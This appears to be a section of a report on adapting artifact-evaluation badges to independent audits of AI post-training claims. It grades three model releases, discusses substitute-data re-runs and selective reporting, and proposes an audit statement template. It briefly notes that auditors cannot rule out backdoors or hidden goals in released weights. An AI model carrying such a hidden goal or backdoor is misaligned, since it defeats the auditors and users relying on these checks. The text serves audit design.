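*Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification by Journals is Possible* (López-Moreno, Dolores-Cuenca and Kim, 2026) proposes letting outsiders earn badges for papers already in print. Any independent group, including students, could send the journal a verification report. The report would link to a public repository with the code and documentation, compare the new results with the original ones, and list the hardware and software. The group would have to attest to its independence. Preferably, the paper's original reviewers would decide whether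 to accept the report. Each paper could earn at most one reproduction badge and one replication badge, with a permanent link to the group's work.

ACM's policy already allowed editors to award badges after publication, although the Reproduced and Replicated badges required a peer-reviewed paper as evidence. SIGMOD also accepts artifacts for papers from past years. López-Moreno and colleagues would make reproductions and replications easier by asking for a report instead of a full paper, and would publicly credit the people who do them.

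The rules from López-Moreno and colleagues would not suit models with private training data. Journals would accept only full verifications, which would probably exclude a re-run with substitute data. When a dataset is restricted, the rules advise verifiers to choose another paper, because repeated demands for access can amount to harassment. That advice works for a student looking for a project, but not for an auditor hired to examine a particular model. Because the rules allow only one badge of each kind, a second team also has little reason to repeat a successful re-run, even though results vary enough between runs that one success may be luck.

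### Applying the badges to post-training

#### Re-runs with substitute data

Suppose a re-run with substitute data produces a model that refuses about as often as the released one. The re-run can't earn Results Replicated, because it used the developer's code. Whether it earns Results Reproduced depends on the definition. It seems to qualify under the current one, given in sysartifacts' *Badges*, which requires only that the team use the authors' artifacts "in part". But ACM's 2020 notice also describes reproduction as using the same experimental setup, and Keahey and colleagues define reproducibility as getting consistent results with the same methods, code and data. By that stricter standard, the re-run earns neither badge.

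Whether the re-run deserves a badge should depend on the developer's claim. If the claim is that the training method teaches models to reason, success with different data supports it and suggests that the method works more widely. "Reproduced with substitute data" would be a fair label. If the claim is that the developer's safety examples taught the model to refuse, the re-run deserves no badge for that claim, even if the refusal rates match closely, because the auditor replaced the examples that needed testing.

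#### Earning badges without the real data

A release can earn the Available and Functional badges and still give an auditor no way to test a cause claim or an absence claim. For example, a developer could put its DPO code, settings and instructions in a public archive with 100 made-up preference pairs. The files would qualify for Available under ACM's policy because they are public and relevant. If the code runs on the made-up pairs, the release could also earn Functional, since ACM accepts stand-ins for proprietary data and PETS allows dummy data for a stage that authors can't otherwise show.

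The reviewers would have followed the rules. But an auditor couldn't tell from the archive which way the real pairs pushed the model, and would have no real data to search for signs of a backdoor.

#### Three releases graded

The table below grades three releases from the earlier inventory, one kind of claim at a time. This is a new use of ACM's badges, not an existing standard. Programming Journal's *Artifact Evaluation*, which offers a badge called Supports Claims, is a partial precedent.

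The grades here have the following meanings:

- **None:** the public material gives an auditor no useful way to test the claim.
- **Available:** an auditor can read relevant material but can't properly test the claim with it.
- **Functional:** an auditor with enough computing power can run a test that would probably expose a seriously false claim.
- **Reproduced:** an independent team has run such a test and its result agreed with the developer's.

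| Kind of claim | Tülu 3 | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Functional: code, data and checkpoints are public | Available: settings are public, but some data and the teachers are not | None: the company described the length penalty only in words |
| Origin | Functional: an auditor can repeat each stage, but could miss a small change | Available: an auditor can compare the settings with the weights | None: no training recipe to compare |
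| Cause | Reproduced for the fall in safety after DPO; Functional for the effect of the safety data | Functional for the effect of public data on a stand-in teacher; None for private data | None |
| Behaviour | Functional | Functional | Functional |
| Absence | None: an auditor can search the data and weights | None: an auditor can search the weights and some data | None: an auditor can search only the weights |

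The one Reproduced grade rests on Bhalla and colleagues' tests of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3, which agreed with Ai2's own safety scores. The two teams used different sets of tests, so the agreement covers the direction of the change but not its size.

A committee that graded Beam as a whole could reasonably give it the Available and Functional badges if Reflection had put the files in a permanent archive. The weights are public, and the templates for customising the model are meant to run. If the committee graded each claim separately, Beam would earn Functional only for claims about behaviour.

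No release gets a grade for absence claims, because readers could easily take even a low grade as partial assurance that the model has no hidden goal.

### How grades can mislead

A missing grade may only mean that no reviewer had the hardware to run the test. D'Elia and colleagues report that reviewers struggle to get powerful GPUs and that some artifacts can run only on their authors' machines. Nemotron 3 Ultra's SFT stage uses 3,072 processors by default, so under a rule like SC25's, reviewers with fewer than about 300 processors would be unlikely to award Results Reproduced even if NVIDIA released all the data.

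Reviewers could borrow the developer's cluster, but D’Elia and colleagues point out that this raises doubts about objectivity. A smaller experiment needs less compute, but smaller models sometimes learn different preferences from the same data. López-Moreno and colleagues acknowledge that often only another large team can check a large team's results. They cite the physics laboratory CERN, which operates two independent detectors so that one can replicate the other's experiments. AI has no comparable arrangement. When auditors lack the resources to run a test, their report should say "not tested" and give the reason, so that readers don't mistake a missing test for a failed one.

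Readers may also mistake a badge for safety approval. Suppose a developer reports that its model complies with 40 per cent of harmful requests, and an auditor gets the same figure. The claim would earn the Results Reproduced badge even though the model is dangerous.

Artifact reviewers also aren't looking for deception. EuroSys designed its review to be collaborative rather than adversarial, which helps honest authors fix their instructions. *The goals of artifact evaluation*, an essay on a personal blog, argues that reviewers are unlikely to notice a correctness problem or faked results. It also points out that when authors show an artifact only to reviewers, the public gets only the badge from the evaluation. Advocates of openness make a similar objection to confidential audits.

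Hiding failed attempts makes badges look more impressive than they are. SIGMOD encourages authors to take part by promising not to reveal unsuccessful attempts. If alignment auditors made the same promise, a developer could hire several and announce only the favourable result. By contrast, the SC24 reviewers' published reports explained why they had withheld some badges as well as why they had awarded others, according to SC25. An auditor can guard against selective reporting by agreeing with the developer in advance to publish the result whatever it is.

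Badges can also become out of date. SC25 requires authors to freeze their artifacts before the committee announces its decisions. D'Elia and colleagues saw authors accidentally delete important scripts or data while tidying their files, and a permanent archive removed one EuroSys artifact at the uploader's request.

Developers often update models after release. A developer might change the default system prompt in the chat template, which could alter the model's behaviour without changing the hash of the weights. Some models, including Beam, also come in more than one numerical precision. A test of one version doesn't cover the others, because rounding the weights more coarsely can change a model's answers.

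### What an audit statement should contain

An audit statement should specify what the auditor tested and what the grade covers. The next table shows an example for an invented model.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | The model refuses 98 per cent of requests for help with weapons, without a content filter |
| Who chose the claim | The hospital that commissioned the audit |
| Model | Hashes of the weights, tokenizer, chat template and generation settings |
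| Dates | Tests run from 9 to 13 November 2026 |
| Artifacts used | The released weights and default system prompt |
| Test | 2,000 new prompts, one answer to each |
| Data not seen | All preference pairs, grading instructions and safety examples |
| Access and payment | Public files only; the hospital paid |
| Tolerance, set in advance | A failure rate between 1 and 3 per cent |
| Result | 44 failures, or 2.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1.6 to 2.9 per cent |
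| Changes and discarded runs | None |
| Claims not tested | Design, origin, cause and absence |
| Grade | Reproduced, for this claim and these files only |

The entry for data not seen needs the most detail, because "some training data was unavailable" could describe a few licensed textbooks or every example that taught the model what to refuse. The auditor should list each kind of missing data, the developer's reason for withholding it, and the claims that could not be tested without it. If the audit used substitute data, the statement should describe that data and link to it where possible.

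For a re-run, the auditor should report the number of training runs, their seeds and the range of results. For a claim that something is absent, the auditor should list the searches and their detection rates. An auditor who saw confidential records should also state their level of access and whether the developer removed anything from the report.

An auditor should also deposit the statement in a permanent public archive that the developer doesn't control. Papers with Code, a website that linked machine learning papers to code and benchmark results, closed in mid-2025. López-Moreno and colleagues say that much of its information is not fully recoverable, including links to independent implementations that outsiders had contributed. If the developer changes any of the files the statement covers, the auditor should issue a new one.
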